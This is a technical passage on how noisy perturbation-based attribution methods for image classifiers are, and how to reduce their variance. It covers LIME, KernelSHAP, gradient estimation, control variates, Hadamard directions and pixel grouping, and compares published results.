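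The intervals also lead to a stopping rule. After a small initial sample, the user can estimate how many masks it will take to bring every coefficient within a chosen distance W of its limit with 95 per cent probability. If all masks have equal weight, the total is about

4v × (1.96/W)²,

where v is the mean squared difference between the outputs and the fitted formula. (Slack and colleagues call W the width of the interval, but in their formula it is the distance from the centre to either end.) With v = 0.01 and W = 0.01, the total is about 1,540 masks, and halving W multiplies it by four. On images of the digit 4, the estimated number of additional masks ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest setting and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones. A fixed default of 1,000 would be wasteful for some images and too small for others.

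A sensible choice of W depends on the number of regions m, even though m does not appear in the formula. If 60 regions share a total contribution of 0.6 equally, each coefficient is 0.01. An interval extending 0.01 on either side of the coefficient reaches zero, so the user can't be sure that a given region matters.

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, avoid this by setting the target relative to the scores. They stop sampling when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest estimated Shapley values. To make feature selection stable, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, test whether the leading candidate is ahead of the next one by more than chance would explain, and draw more perturbations if it isn't.

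A relative stopping rule needs a strict threshold when there are very many scores. Among 150,528 estimates that are pure noise, the highest and lowest are typically about nine standard errors apart, so the standard error is about 11 per cent of the gap. Any looser threshold would accept a map that contains no information. A threshold of 1 per cent avoids this, but for a gradient whose values follow a normal distribution, it requires about 120 directions per input, or 18 million for a 224×224 colour image.

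### Repeated LIME runs on photographs and documents

With a few dozen regions, the rankings are fairly stable. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) explained Inception v3's classification of each of 100 photographs ten times with LIME and two variants, keeping the superpixels the same and drawing new masks each time. For each photograph, they measured how well the runs agreed on the order of the ten superpixels with the largest average scores in magnitude.

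| Method | How it fills hidden superpixels | Mean Kendall's W | Equivalent mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Average colour | 0.889 | 0.88 |
| LILI | Content generated by LaMa | 0.852 | 0.84 |
| LIME-G | Content generated by DeepFill | 0.723 | 0.69 |

LaMa and DeepFill are inpainting models, which fill a gap in an image with plausible content. LIME's result roughly matches the earlier formulas. With 60 regions, 1,000 masks and an R² of 0.5, the relative error of the regression was 0.06, which implies a cosine of about 0.94 between two runs. Ranking only the ten strongest regions leaves out those with scores near zero, whose order would be mostly noise.

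Lindl and colleagues suggest two reasons why the variants agree less well. LIME fills a given superpixel with the same colour every time, but an inpainting model's fill depends on which other superpixels are hidden. They also enlarged the hidden areas by five pixels in this test, so that neighbouring areas overlapped. Both make the effect of one region depend on the others, and regression can average out these interactions only with more masks.

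They also cropped each image to the smallest rectangle around the most important regions and checked how confidently the network still recognised it. The most repeatable method did not score best on this measure, and LILI did better than LIME. In a photograph of a sticking plaster, LILI ranked the plaster first, but LIME failed to do so with any of eight simple fills, a mistake that repeating the run would not reveal.

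In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) used LIME to explain a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices and forms. They varied the number and shape of the image regions and used between 100 and 8,000 masks per explanation. Agreement between runs rose with the number of masks and fell with the number of regions.

They also computed deletion and insertion scores. For the deletion score, they hid the regions one at a time, from most to least important, and averaged the network's confidence over the steps. A good explanation makes the confidence drop early, so a low score is better. For the insertion score, they started with a fully hidden page and revealed the regions in the same order, so a high score is better.

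| Regions | Spearman correlation between runs | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 grid | 0.975 | 0.126 | 0.589 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.031 | 0.764 |
| Text boxes and a 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.133 | 0.522 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.089 | 0.374 |
| Text boxes and a 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.084 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and a 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.090 | 0.266 |
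| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.073 | 0.080 |

Adding a 30×10 grid to the text boxes creates up to 300 more regions. Telnoff and colleagues used no penalty in the regression, so with only 100 masks it has no unique solution for that many regions. Quickshift, LIME's usual algorithm for photographs, split the text into many irregular pieces and gave the least repeatable rankings.

Many of the documents carry identification codes that reveal their type, and the network had learned to use them. In a sample of 60 documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code first in 15. On those 15, LIME with SLIC superpixels put the code among its top five regions only five times, and in the other ten the code ranked about 39th on average. SLIC had merged the small code with its surroundings. Repeated SLIC runs still agreed fairly well, at 0.792, so a user might have trusted maps that hid the network's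 use of the codes.

### How close estimated gradients come to the true gradient

Estimating a score for every pixel is much harder. Zhang and colleagues compared their likelihood-ratio estimate with the gradient from backpropagation, using between 10 and 100,000 noisy copies of an image. Both were gradients of the loss, not of a class score. The table compares the measured cosine similarities with the values of √(n/(n + d + 1)) for a 224×224 colour image. Each of the last two columns adjusts the formula for one possible cause of error, with its size chosen to match the result for 100,000 copies.

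| Noisy copies | Measured | Formula | Formula with a one-point offset | Formula with smoothing bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 3.1% | 2.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.8% | 8.1% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 10,000 | 11.4% | 25% | 6.6% | 8.1% |
| 100,000 | 20.5% | 63% | 20.5% | 20.5% |

The estimate was still poor after 100,000 queries, which would take nearly 17 minutes at 100 queries a second. The formula predicts the measured similarity well at 1,000 copies, but at 100,000 it predicts about three times the measured value.

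One possible cause is the offset in the one-point estimate, which also appears in Zhang and colleagues' variance formula. The offset would explain the 20.5 per cent only if the loss were about 3.8 times as large as the change the noise typically causes in it. This is possible because the noise can raise the loss a great deal.

The other possible explanation is smoothing. The estimate converges to the gradient of the smoothed model, but it is compared with the plain gradient. A cosine of only 0.32 between the two would also give 20.5 per cent at 100,000 copies. Zhang and colleagues list a noise variance of 1.0 among their settings for saliency maps. If they standardised the pixel values first, as is usual for these networks, this noise has a standard deviation of about a quarter of the brightness range, compared with the 10 to 20 per cent that SmoothGrad normally uses.

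Neither cause fits the whole column. Either would lower the similarity by about the same factor in every row until n approaches d, yet the measured values match or exceed the formula up to about 1,000 copies. From 10,000 to 100,000 copies, both adjusted formulas rise by a factor of at least 2.5, but the measured similarity rises by a factor of only 1.8. The value for 10 copies is also suspicious because it is above √(n/d), the limit for every method, which is 0.8 per cent here. Something else about the test must therefore have differed from the formula's assumptions, perhaps how the similarities were computed.

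Repeating the run with 100,000 copies would show whether the offset or smoothing is responsible for the error. If it is the offset, the error would be noise, and two runs would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.04. If it is smoothing, both runs would be close to the same wrong vector, and their cosine similarity would be about 0.40. Zhang and colleagues measured only the similarity to the true gradient, so their results do not show how much each cause contributes.

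### GEEX with 5,000 queries

Cai and Wunder tested GEEX with 5,000 queries on small and large images and compared it with integrated gradients. For their deletion score, they remove pixels in order of attribution and average the fraction of its confidence that the network has lost. A higher score is therefore better, unlike with the deletion score above.

A pixel was removed either by giving it its value in the baseline image or by replacing it with Gaussian noise. The baseline image is black for the handwritten digits and a blurred copy of the photograph for ImageNet.

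| Method | Digits, baseline | Digits, Gaussian | ImageNet, baseline | ImageNet, Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (exact) | 0.943 | 0.942 | 0.881 | 0.916 |
| GEEX | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| SmoothGrad (exact gradients) | 0.884 | 0.845 | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| Estimated gradient | 0.883 | 0.852 | 0.381 | 0.729 |
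| Random order | 0.309 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX does as well as integrated gradients on the digits, which have 784 inputs, but does worse on the photographs, which have 268,203, most clearly with baseline replacement. Cai and Wunder attribute this to the higher variance and show that the gap narrows as the number of queries increases.

The effect of variance is easier to see in the rows for SmoothGrad and the estimated gradient. Both methods estimate a smoothed gradient, but only SmoothGrad uses exact gradients. On the digits with Gaussian replacement, they score 0.845 and 0.852, so 5,000 queries are enough. On ImageNet with the same kind of replacement, SmoothGrad scores 0.856 and the estimated gradient 0.729, slightly below the 0.743 for removing pixels in random order. This contrast is consistent with the formula, which predicts a cosine similarity of about 0.87 for the digits and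 0.10 for the photographs with 2,500 mirrored pairs.

The ImageNet results with baseline replacement look similar but have a different cause. Both methods score below random order, and sampling noise cannot be the reason because SmoothGrad uses exact gradients. Cai and Wunder attribute the low scores to saturation. The scores may also be low because a plain gradient ignores how far each pixel is from its replacement. For example, replacing a pixel in a smooth patch of sky with its blurred value changes almost nothing, even if its derivative is large.

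Integrated gradients and GEEX both multiply each pixel's score by that pixel's difference from the baseline. This helps them in the test but makes GEEX's 0.795 harder to interpret. Even random numbers multiplied by that difference would tend to rank pixels on edges and textures first, because those pixels differ most from the blurred baseline, and would probably beat a random order. The comparison does not include this control, so it is unclear how much of GEEX's lead over random order comes from its gradient estimates.

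### Why did less accurate gradients score better?

Zhang and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests, and the results seem to contradict their own similarity measurements. They used four gradient-based methods to make maps for four networks, from both true and estimated gradients. The maps from estimated gradients scored better in all 32 comparisons. For ResNet-18, for example, using estimates lowered the deletion score of integrated gradients from 11.9 to 10.3 per cent, where lower is better, and raised the insertion score from 62.2 to 64.8. In the similarity measurements, estimates from 1,000 copies, the number also used for the maps, had a cosine similarity of only 7.8 per cent to the true gradient.

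Smoothing explains part of this, because a smoothed gradient tends to do better in such tests than a plain one. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that SmoothGrad with 50 samples improved a similar pixel-removal score from 5.91 to 5.17, where lower is better. Zhang and colleagues' own results show the same advantage when both methods use true gradients:

| ResNet-18 | Deletion score (lower is better) | Insertion score (higher is better) |
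|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, true | 15.7 | 58.2 |
| Plain gradient, estimated | 15.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad, true | 13.9 | 60.9 |
| SmoothGrad, estimated | 12.4 | 61.3 |

The estimate of the plain gradient falls between the true plain gradient and true SmoothGrad on both scores for all four networks, as expected of a noisy approximation to the smoothed gradient. Its low similarity to the plain gradient therefore matters less, because the plain gradient was not the best map to imitate.

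But smoothing less easily explains why estimated SmoothGrad beats true SmoothGrad, which is already smooth. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the estimation noise smooths the gradient further and brings out more robust features. Their method does add noise twice here. Giving true SmoothGrad the same total noise would test this explanation, but they used a noise variance of 1.0 for it throughout.

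The deletion tests also used different settings from the similarity measurements. Their maps were made by adding noise to one of nine image blocks at a time, which makes the estimates more accurate. The maps' similarity to the true gradient may therefore have been considerably higher than 7.8 per cent.

Myana and colleagues point out that deletion and insertion scores use only the order of the pixels, so they ignore any noise that leaves the order unchanged. But noise that reduces the cosine to 0.08 changes the order almost completely, and a deletion test on a linear classifier would detect it. Suppose that the true scores and the errors both follow normal distributions, and that removing a pixel lowers the output by its true score. A map with a cosine of c then achieves, on average, a fraction c of the exact order's advantage over a random one, which would be 8 per cent for a cosine of 0.08.

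A neural network is not linear, and removing scattered pixels can make the whole image unrecognizable to it. In Cai and Wunder's test with Gaussian replacement, a random order scored 0.743 and the best method 0.916, which leaves little room to tell maps apart. Zhang and colleagues do not report the score for a random order, so one can't tell how close a map with no information about the network could come to the deletion score of 12.4 per cent. Cai and Wunder did include a random order, and the estimated gradient failed to beat it on photographs.

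In the document study by Telnoff and colleagues, Quickshift had the second-best deletion score of the nine segmentations tested, but the worst insertion score and the least repeatable rankings. Covering almost any part of a page probably lowered the network's confidence, so hiding regions in an unreliable order still produced a good deletion score.

Even a trustworthy deletion score applies only to groups of pixels. If a test removes 1 per cent of a 224×224 image at a time, each step removes about 500 pixels, and shuffling the attribution values among those pixels leaves the deletion score unchanged. A good deletion score can show that the most highly ranked parts of the image matter to the classifier as a group, but not that any particular pixel's value is right or would be similar on the next run.

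## Reducing variance by choosing the perturbations better

Some of the noise in a pixel map comes from parts of the output unrelated to the gradient, or from perturbations that repeat earlier measurements. Better perturbations can remove this noise while still treating every pixel as a separate unknown, but some noise remains because n outputs are too few to determine d derivatives.

### Subtracting a quantity with a known average

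Subtracting the unperturbed output f(x) turns the one-point estimate into the two-point forward estimate. The subtracted term, f(x)·u/σ, is a control variate, a random quantity that varies with the noise in an estimate and has a known average, here zero. For a linear function with gradient a, one extra query in total removes the f(x)² term from the relative error and leaves (d + 1)/n. In the earlier example, this cut the number of directions needed by a factor of about 400. If f(x) is already close to zero, subtracting it gains nothing.

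With large perturbations, the best constant to subtract is close to the average output on the perturbed images, not f(x). In the earlier RISE example, subtracting the average output of 0.4 reduced the relative noise variance from 0.17 to 0.01. If the classifier gives the full image a probability of 0.95, subtracting 0.95 instead would raise the variance to 0.55² + 0.1² = 0.31, which is worse than subtracting nothing. The average can be estimated from the outputs already sampled, so it takes no extra queries. Subtracting the sample average in a gradient estimate shrinks every component by the same factor, (n − 1)/n, which leaves the heatmap unchanged.

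A control variate can also be more than a constant. The general formula is

adjusted estimate = estimate − c × (control − its known average),

and the best c is the covariance of the estimate and the control divided by the variance of the control. If their correlation is ρ, a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance remains. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81 per cent of it, and a correlation of 0 removes none.

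*Stabilizing Estimates of Shapley Values with Control Variates* (2023) applies this to Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP, with a second Shapley estimate as the control. The user has to estimate the variance and covariance from the same run. This is easy for Shapley sampling, which averages independent changes in the output, but harder for KernelSHAP. The paper gives three methods for KernelSHAP, one of which occasionally produced very inaccurate values.

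### Mirrored pairs

Subtracting the two values in a mirrored pair cancels every even-order term of the Taylor expansion, including f(x) and the curvature term. However, each mirrored pair takes two queries, whereas forward differences need one query per direction plus a single shared baseline query. With q queries on a linear function, the relative error is 2(d + 1)/q for mirrored pairs and about (d + 1)/q for forward differences. Hübotter and colleagues use forward differences throughout for this reason.

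A user can find out which is better by querying a few dozen pairs. For each pair, split the change in the output into an odd part and an even part:

odd = [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)]/2
even = [f(x + σu) + f(x − σu)]/2 − f(x).

With q queries, the squared error is proportional to (odd² + even²)/q for forward differences and to 2·odd²/q for mirrored pairs, averaged over directions. Mirroring therefore reduces the error only if the even part is typically larger than the odd part. If f(x) = 5.00 and the pair returns 5.30 and 4.80, the odd part is 0.25 and the even part is 0.05. If other pairs are similar, forward differences need only about half as many queries as mirrored pairs to reach the same error.

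For a small step on a ReLU network, the even part is usually tiny because the network is linear within each piece. Mirroring makes more sense with the large perturbations that imitate SmoothGrad. It also suits methods such as GEEX, in which every direction starts from a different point on a path, because a forward difference can't share a baseline query there and would also take two queries per direction.

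### Orthogonal directions and Hadamard patterns

Two independent random directions usually overlap a little, so they partly measure the same thing. Choosing all n directions at right angles to each other removes the overlap. If each has length √d, the average of (a·u)u is exactly d/n times p, the projection of a onto the space that the directions span. The squared length of p averages (n/d)|a|², so the relative error is

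(d/n)² × (n/d) − 2 × (d/n) × (n/d) + 1 = d/n − 1.

Independent Gaussian directions give a relative error of (d + 1)/n. Making them orthogonal lowers this error by about 1, whatever d and n are, which removes all of it when n = d. For a 28×28 digit and 500 directions, the cosine similarity with the true gradient rises from 0.62 to 0.80. For a 224×224 colour image and 5,000 directions, the relative error only falls from 30.1 to 29.1, and the cosine similarity rises from 0.179 to 0.182. Random directions in so many dimensions are already almost perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.003 between them, so there is little overlap to remove.

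Orthogonal directions require no extra queries, but making 5,000 random directions orthogonal for this image takes about four trillion multiplications, and storing them requires space for 753 million numbers.

Sign patterns from a Hadamard matrix avoid this work. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are perpendicular to each other. A simple rule gives each entry, so the matrix doesn't have to be stored. The four directions in the earlier three-input example come from a 4×4 Hadamard matrix with one column left out. An estimate from one of these directions, chosen at random, had a relative error of 2, but averaging the estimates from all four gives the exact gradient, (2, −1, 3).

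Hadamard matrices do not exist in every size, but two of them can be combined into one whose size is the product of theirs. Matrices with 28, 28, 12 and 16 rows combine into one with 150,528 rows, the input dimension of a 224×224 colour image. When a user can use only some of the rows, picking them at random and flipping the signs of randomly chosen columns keeps the method from always missing the same image patterns.

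Berahas and colleagues describe orthogonal directions as rotated finite differences. If the outputs are exact, using all d directions has no advantage over changing one value at a time. But if each output has an independent random error, the full set of Hadamard patterns reduces the effect of that error on nearly every derivative by a factor of at least √d, or 388, for the same step size. However, the perturbed images are √d times as far from the original, so curvature affects the estimates more.

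### Solving for the gradient instead of averaging

A user can also get the benefit of orthogonal directions after the queries, from directions that are not orthogonal. Let U be the n×d matrix whose rows are the directions, and let y hold the n measured slopes. Of all gradients that match these slopes, the shortest is

g = Uᵀ(UUᵀ)⁻¹y.

On a linear function, the fit gives p again, which is the best possible estimate without prior knowledge of the gradient. The cosine similarity is √(n/d) for any n independent directions. The fit needs no extra queries, only about as much computation as making the directions orthogonal. If the directions are already orthogonal, it gives the same heatmap as averaging.

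Fitting can magnify errors when the number of directions n is close to d. With imprecise outputs, Berahas and colleagues' error bound for a full set of d directions of at most unit length is the forward-difference bound multiplied by the norm of the inverse of the direction matrix. This norm is 1 for orthogonal unit directions but can be very large if some directions nearly coincide. With Gaussian directions and n = 0.9d, random output errors add about ten times as much squared error as with orthogonal directions of the same length. With 5,000 directions on the 224×224 image, they add only about 3 per cent more.

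### Minimum-variance and unbiased directions

Random signs and directions from a sphere have a slightly smaller error than Gaussian directions because their length is fixed. For a linear function with gradient a, if u is not biased towards any direction, the squared length of a single-direction estimate averages d|a|² when every u has length √d, and more when the length varies. Independent directions cannot reduce the error further without knowledge of the gradient.

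Ma and Huang use fixed-length directions in their unbiased estimators, which remove the error from a finite step size. The number of queries per direction depends on the version. The four-query version needs up to three new queries per direction if all directions share f(x), so its relative error on a linear function is about 3(d − 1)/q with q queries. A forward difference is already unbiased in that case and needs a third as many queries for the same error.

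Their three-query version measures either the basic slope or a correction to it, chosen at random with equal probability. On a linear function the correction is zero, so about half the draws return zero. Doubling the other half to keep the average right roughly doubles the variance. These estimators are therefore useful when a user can make enough queries for the bias to matter, which is rarely the case for a large image.

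### Pairing each mask with its complement

Masks have no step size, but they do have mirror images. The complement of a mask shows every region that the mask hides and hides every region that it shows. For coin-toss masks, let v(z) be the output for mask z. The paired estimate of a region's effect is

βᵢ = average of [v(z) − v(1 − z)] × (2zᵢ − 1).

Pairing each mask with its complement is the mirrored gradient estimate with masks in place of noise. If hidden and visible regions are coded as −1 and +1, pairing cancels the constant part of the output and every interaction between an even number of regions. Shapley values do not depend on these terms either, so cancelling them removes noise without changing the result.

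In a regression, the additive effects already cancel, so only the interactions add noise. For a fixed number of queries, pairing removes the noise from even interactions but doubles the noise variance from odd ones, because both masks of a pair give the same information about the odd part. In the earlier example with 60 regions, 1,000 masks and an R² of 0.5, the relative error of the regression was 0.06. Pairing lowers that error to 0.024 if even interactions cause 80 per cent of it, but raises it to 0.096 if they cause only 20 per cent.

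Covert and Lee introduced pairing for KernelSHAP. They prove that it reduces the variance of the unbiased version if the model meets a certain condition, and they note that some models may not. *Shapley Values* later proved for large samples that pairing helps ordinary KernelSHAP. Covert and Lee also measured how many samples each version needed for the same accuracy on four sets of tabular data, relative to paired KernelSHAP:

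| Method | Census income | Bank marketing | German credit | Breast cancer genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 381 | 176 | 17,437 | 90 |
| Unbiased KernelSHAP, paired | 129 | 91 | 422 | 40 |
| KernelSHAP | 12.7 | 7.4 | 13.7 | 2.5 |
| KernelSHAP, paired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pairing reduced the number of samples KernelSHAP needed by a factor of nine on average. The gain was smallest for the breast cancer data, which had 100 inputs. The difference between the unbiased and ordinary versions was even larger, because the ordinary version avoids noise by fitting all the effects together in a regression. The bias of ordinary KernelSHAP was negligible in these tests.

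### Leverage-score sampling

A regression's accuracy also depends on which masks it includes. A mask's leverage score measures how much the mask can influence the fit, and sampling masks in proportion to their scores is a standard way to get an accurate regression from few samples. Computing the scores for all 2ᵐ masks of m regions would be impractical, but Musco and Witter found that a mask showing s regions has a score of 1 divided by the number of masks that show s regions. The user can therefore draw s uniformly from 1 to m − 1 and then choose s regions at random.

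With 60 regions, only 3 per cent of the masks in Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, show only one region or hide only one, compared with 22 per cent in KernelSHAP. Leverage SHAP reweights the masks so that the regression still targets Shapley values. It also samples masks in pairs and avoids repeats.

Leverage SHAP was tested on eight tabular datasets with tree models, for which exact Shapley values are available. Its average error was about half that of the optimized KernelSHAP in the SHAP software, which already pairs its masks. On the Communities dataset, with ten queries per input, the mean relative error was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimized version and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. In a separate comparison, pairing alone reduced the error by a factor of roughly four or more, so most of the improvement over plain KernelSHAP probably comes from pairing.

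On a perfectly additive model, where any regression with enough masks is exact, the choice of sampling rule makes no difference.

### Regression as a control variate

Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, combine regression with averaging. They fit a simple function h to the outputs of some of the masks and compute its Shapley values exactly. They then use other masks to estimate the Shapley values of the remainder, v − h, by averaging:

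φᵢ(v) ≈ φᵢ(h) + average of [v(S) − h(S)] × wᵢ(S).

Here S is the set of visible regions, and the weight wᵢ(S) depends on how many regions S contains and whether region i is one of them. The function h is a learned control variate, so the variance depends on the squared difference between v and h instead of v². The two groups of masks swap roles so every mask contributes to both steps. The estimate is unbiased even if h fits v badly.

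If h is linear and the user fits and corrects it on the same masks, the correction is zero and the method is identical to Leverage SHAP. But h can also be a set of decision trees, which can learn interactions. Across eight datasets, the error was up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP.

These gains require enough samples to fit the trees, and with few samples the tree version did worse than KernelSHAP. The experiments used between 10 and 640 queries per input. A 224×224 image has 50,176 pixels, so even 10 queries per pixel would total about half a million. The number of queries needed for Witter and colleagues' guarantee also grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

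The results for pairing, leverage scores and regression adjustment all come from tabular data. The closest evidence for images comes from Chen and colleagues' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose images have at most 3,072 values.

### Sobol and HSIC attribution

Random points leave gaps and clusters, which quasi-random sequences avoid by filling the space more evenly. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, used such a sequence to choose masks. Their masks take any value between 0 and 1, so a region can also be partly faded. The score of region i is its total Sobol index:

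the average variance of the output when only mask value i varies, divided by the total variance of the output.

The index includes every interaction involving the region. For an additive model, it is proportional to the square of the region's effect, so it doesn't show whether the region raises or lowers the class score.

In 2021, Fel and colleagues reported explanations as good as or better than the best existing ones with about half as many queries. Spacing the masks evenly has a limited benefit, however. The standard bound on the error from n quasi-random points is proportional to (log n)ᵐ/n, where m is the number of regions. For 64 regions, this bound does not start to fall until n is about 6 × 10²⁷. Even spacing helps in practice only if the output depends mainly on a few regions or on simple combinations of them.

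Estimating the Sobol index also takes more queries as the number of regions, m, grows, because the estimator has to change each region separately. An efficient scheme takes N(m + 2) queries, where N is the number of base masks. With N = 32, this is 2,112 queries for 64 regions and 1.6 million for 50,176 single pixels. Fel and colleagues therefore scored patches on a coarse grid.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, replaced the Sobol index with a measure called HSIC, for Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion. It compares every pair of queries and checks whether the outputs tend to be more alike when region i has the same state in both. The formula is

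HSICᵢ = tr(KHLH)/(n − 1)².

Each entry of the n×n matrix K records whether region i has the same state in two queries, and each entry of L measures how similar their outputs are. The matrix H subtracts averages. The same n queries work for all the regions and can also be used to measure interactions between pairs of regions.

Novello and colleagues reported explanations as faithful as those of the best earlier black-box methods, computed up to eight times faster. But noise from other regions still affects HSIC. If one measures the similarity of two outputs by their product, HSIC is proportional to the squared covariance between the output and zᵢ, the same covariance that LIME and RISE estimate. The paper's similarity measure can also detect other kinds of dependence, such as a region that makes the output more variable without changing its average.

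HSIC, a faster method, followed Sobol attribution within a year. Both papers compared their methods only with those available at the time, so their results don't show how either method ranks against paired or leverage-score sampling.

### Reusing one set of noise

GEEX reuses stored noise, which avoids generating new noise for each image but doesn't reduce the number of queries. Cai and Wunder point out that reuse makes more elaborate designs practical, including orthogonal directions, because the user has to construct them only once, though they use only mirrored pairs.

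Reusing the same perturbations across images also makes the difference between their maps more accurate when their gradients are similar. For gradient estimates on linear functions with gradients a and a′, the squared error in this difference is (d + 1)|a − a′|²/n with shared noise and (d + 1)(|a|² + |a′|²)/n with fresh noise. When the gradients differ by a tenth of their length, sharing the noise makes this error about 200 times smaller. But the squared error relative to the squared difference is still (d + 1)/n, so estimating a small change in the gradient to a given relative accuracy takes as many perturbations as estimating the gradient. Shared noise also gives images with similar gradients similar errors, which averaging their maps does not remove.

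Cai and Wunder's simpler version of GEEX wastes queries by using the same noise vectors at every position on a path. With 50 positions and 100 directions, it makes 5,000 queries but explores only 100 directions. If the gradient hardly changes along the path, the squared error is 50 times what 5,000 separate directions would give. The final version avoids this by drawing a position for each noise vector.

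### Perturbations shaped to the data

Hübotter and colleagues favour the strong patterns in a layer's inputs by multiplying random noise by C^(κ/2), where C is a matrix that records those patterns. When κ is 0, the noise is equally strong in every direction. As κ grows, more of the noise goes into the strong patterns, until only the strongest one remains. In their tests, agreement with the gradient from backpropagation improved steadily up to κ = 1 and levelled off by about κ = 2.

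This reduces variance but biases the average estimate towards the strong patterns. Dividing by the same matrix afterwards removes the bias but amplifies the noise in the weak patterns.

The gradient for an image is a combination of the first layer's weights, whereas the gradient for a layer's weights is built from that layer's inputs. An outsider can't see the first layer's weights and so can't use them to choose the perturbations. Shaping the noise to match patterns common in photographs helps only if the classifier's gradient follows those patterns, which isn't guaranteed. If it doesn't, the estimate becomes more precise in directions that contribute little to the gradient.

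### A comparison at the same number of queries

The table compares the gradient estimators on a 224×224 colour image, assuming a linear function and exact outputs. Query totals include the baseline query for methods that need one. The one-point row assumes a score 20 times as large as the typical change.

| Method | Cosine similarity, 5,000 queries | Cosine similarity, 150,529 queries |
|---|---|---|
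| One-point | 0.009 | 0.05 |
| Four-query unbiased | 0.105 | 0.50 |
| Mirrored pairs | 0.128 | 0.58 |
| Forward differences, Gaussian or random signs | 0.179 | 0.71 |
| Forward differences, orthogonal directions | 0.182 | 1 |
| Forward differences, least-squares fit | 0.182 | 1 |
| One value at a time, in random order | 0.182 | 1 |
| Limit for any method, √(n/d) | 0.182 | 1 |

At 5,000 queries, subtracting the baseline makes by far the largest difference. Using one shared baseline instead of mirroring each perturbation helps as much as doubling the number of queries. Switching from random to orthogonal directions helps only as much as adding about 170 queries, and it removes the last of the avoidable noise. Even with orthogonal directions, reaching a cosine similarity of 0.5 takes 37,632 directions, a quarter of the input dimension d, compared with 50,176 for plain averaging.

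## Perturbing groups of pixels instead of single pixels

With 5,000 queries and 150,528 unknowns, no choice of perturbations can raise the average cosine similarity above 0.182 without prior knowledge of the gradient. Perturbing groups of pixels together reduces the number of unknowns and therefore the noise, but it gives only one number per group and loses any variation in the gradient within each group.

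### The trade-off between bias and variance

Suppose a group contains four pixels with derivatives 3, 1, 2 and 2. If every perturbation adds the same amount to all four, the outputs depend only on the sum of the derivatives, 8, and the estimate for each pixel is their mean, 2. The squared length of (2, 2, 2, 2) is 16 and that of the true derivatives is 18, so grouping keeps 89 per cent of the squared length. If the derivatives are 3, −1, 2 and −2, the mean is 0.5 and grouping keeps only 6 per cent, because derivatives of opposite sign cancel.

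In general, let every perturbation be a combination of m perpendicular patterns, such as one pattern for each cell of a grid. Let p be the projection of the gradient a onto the space that these patterns span, and let ρ = |p|²/|a|² be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies in this space. On a linear function the outputs depend only on p, so an average over n Gaussian directions estimates p with a relative error of (m + 1)/n. The missing part, a − p, is perpendicular to p and to the noise, so the squared errors add up:

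relative error = (1 − ρ) + ρ(m + 1)/n.

The first term is bias, which more queries do not reduce. The second is variance, which now depends on m instead of d. The cosine similarity with the true gradient is

cosine similarity ≈ √ρ × √(n/(n + m + 1)).

Work on training language models without backpropagation uses the same idea. *Zeroth-Order Fine-Tuning of LLMs in Random Subspaces* (2024) proves that the variance grows linearly with the subspace's dimension, and that the estimate's cosine similarity to the gradient inside the subspace depends only on that dimension. However, *Powering Up Zeroth-Order Training via Subspace Gradient Orthogonalization* (2026) points out that such an estimate corresponds to the projected gradient, not the full one. Its similarity to the full gradient also contains the factor √ρ.

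For a randomly chosen subspace, ρ averages m/d, so the loss from √ρ outweighs the gain from having fewer unknowns. Grouping helps only if the groups match the gradient. They match perfectly in the earlier example of an enlarged photograph, where the classifier first averages each block of four pixels. Grouping the pixels in each block gives ρ = 1 and removes three quarters of the unknowns without bias.

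### Choosing the number of groups for 5,000 directions

Li, Xu and colleagues measured ρ in *QEBA* (2020), a paper on fooling classifiers that return only a label. With a subspace of one sixteenth of the input dimension, the projected gradient was half as long as the full gradient, so ρ was 0.25. For 100 queries on a 224×224 colour image, their formula then gives a cosine similarity of about 0.04, compared with 0.02 without grouping. (They report about 0.06, which is more than the formula allows.)

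The rule ρ = √(m/d) matches this measurement. One measurement cannot establish the rule, but the rule is a reasonable illustration of a rough gradient. For a smoother gradient, the table uses the fourth root of m/d. The first three rows correspond to grids of 7×7, 16×16 and 64×64 cells, with the three colours changing together.

| Dimensions m | Rough: ρ | Rough: relative error | Rough: cosine | Smooth: ρ | Smooth: relative error | Smooth: cosine |
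|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.36 |
| 256 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 4,096 | 0.16 | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| 150,528 | 1 | 30.1 | 0.18 | 1 | 30.1 | 0.18 |

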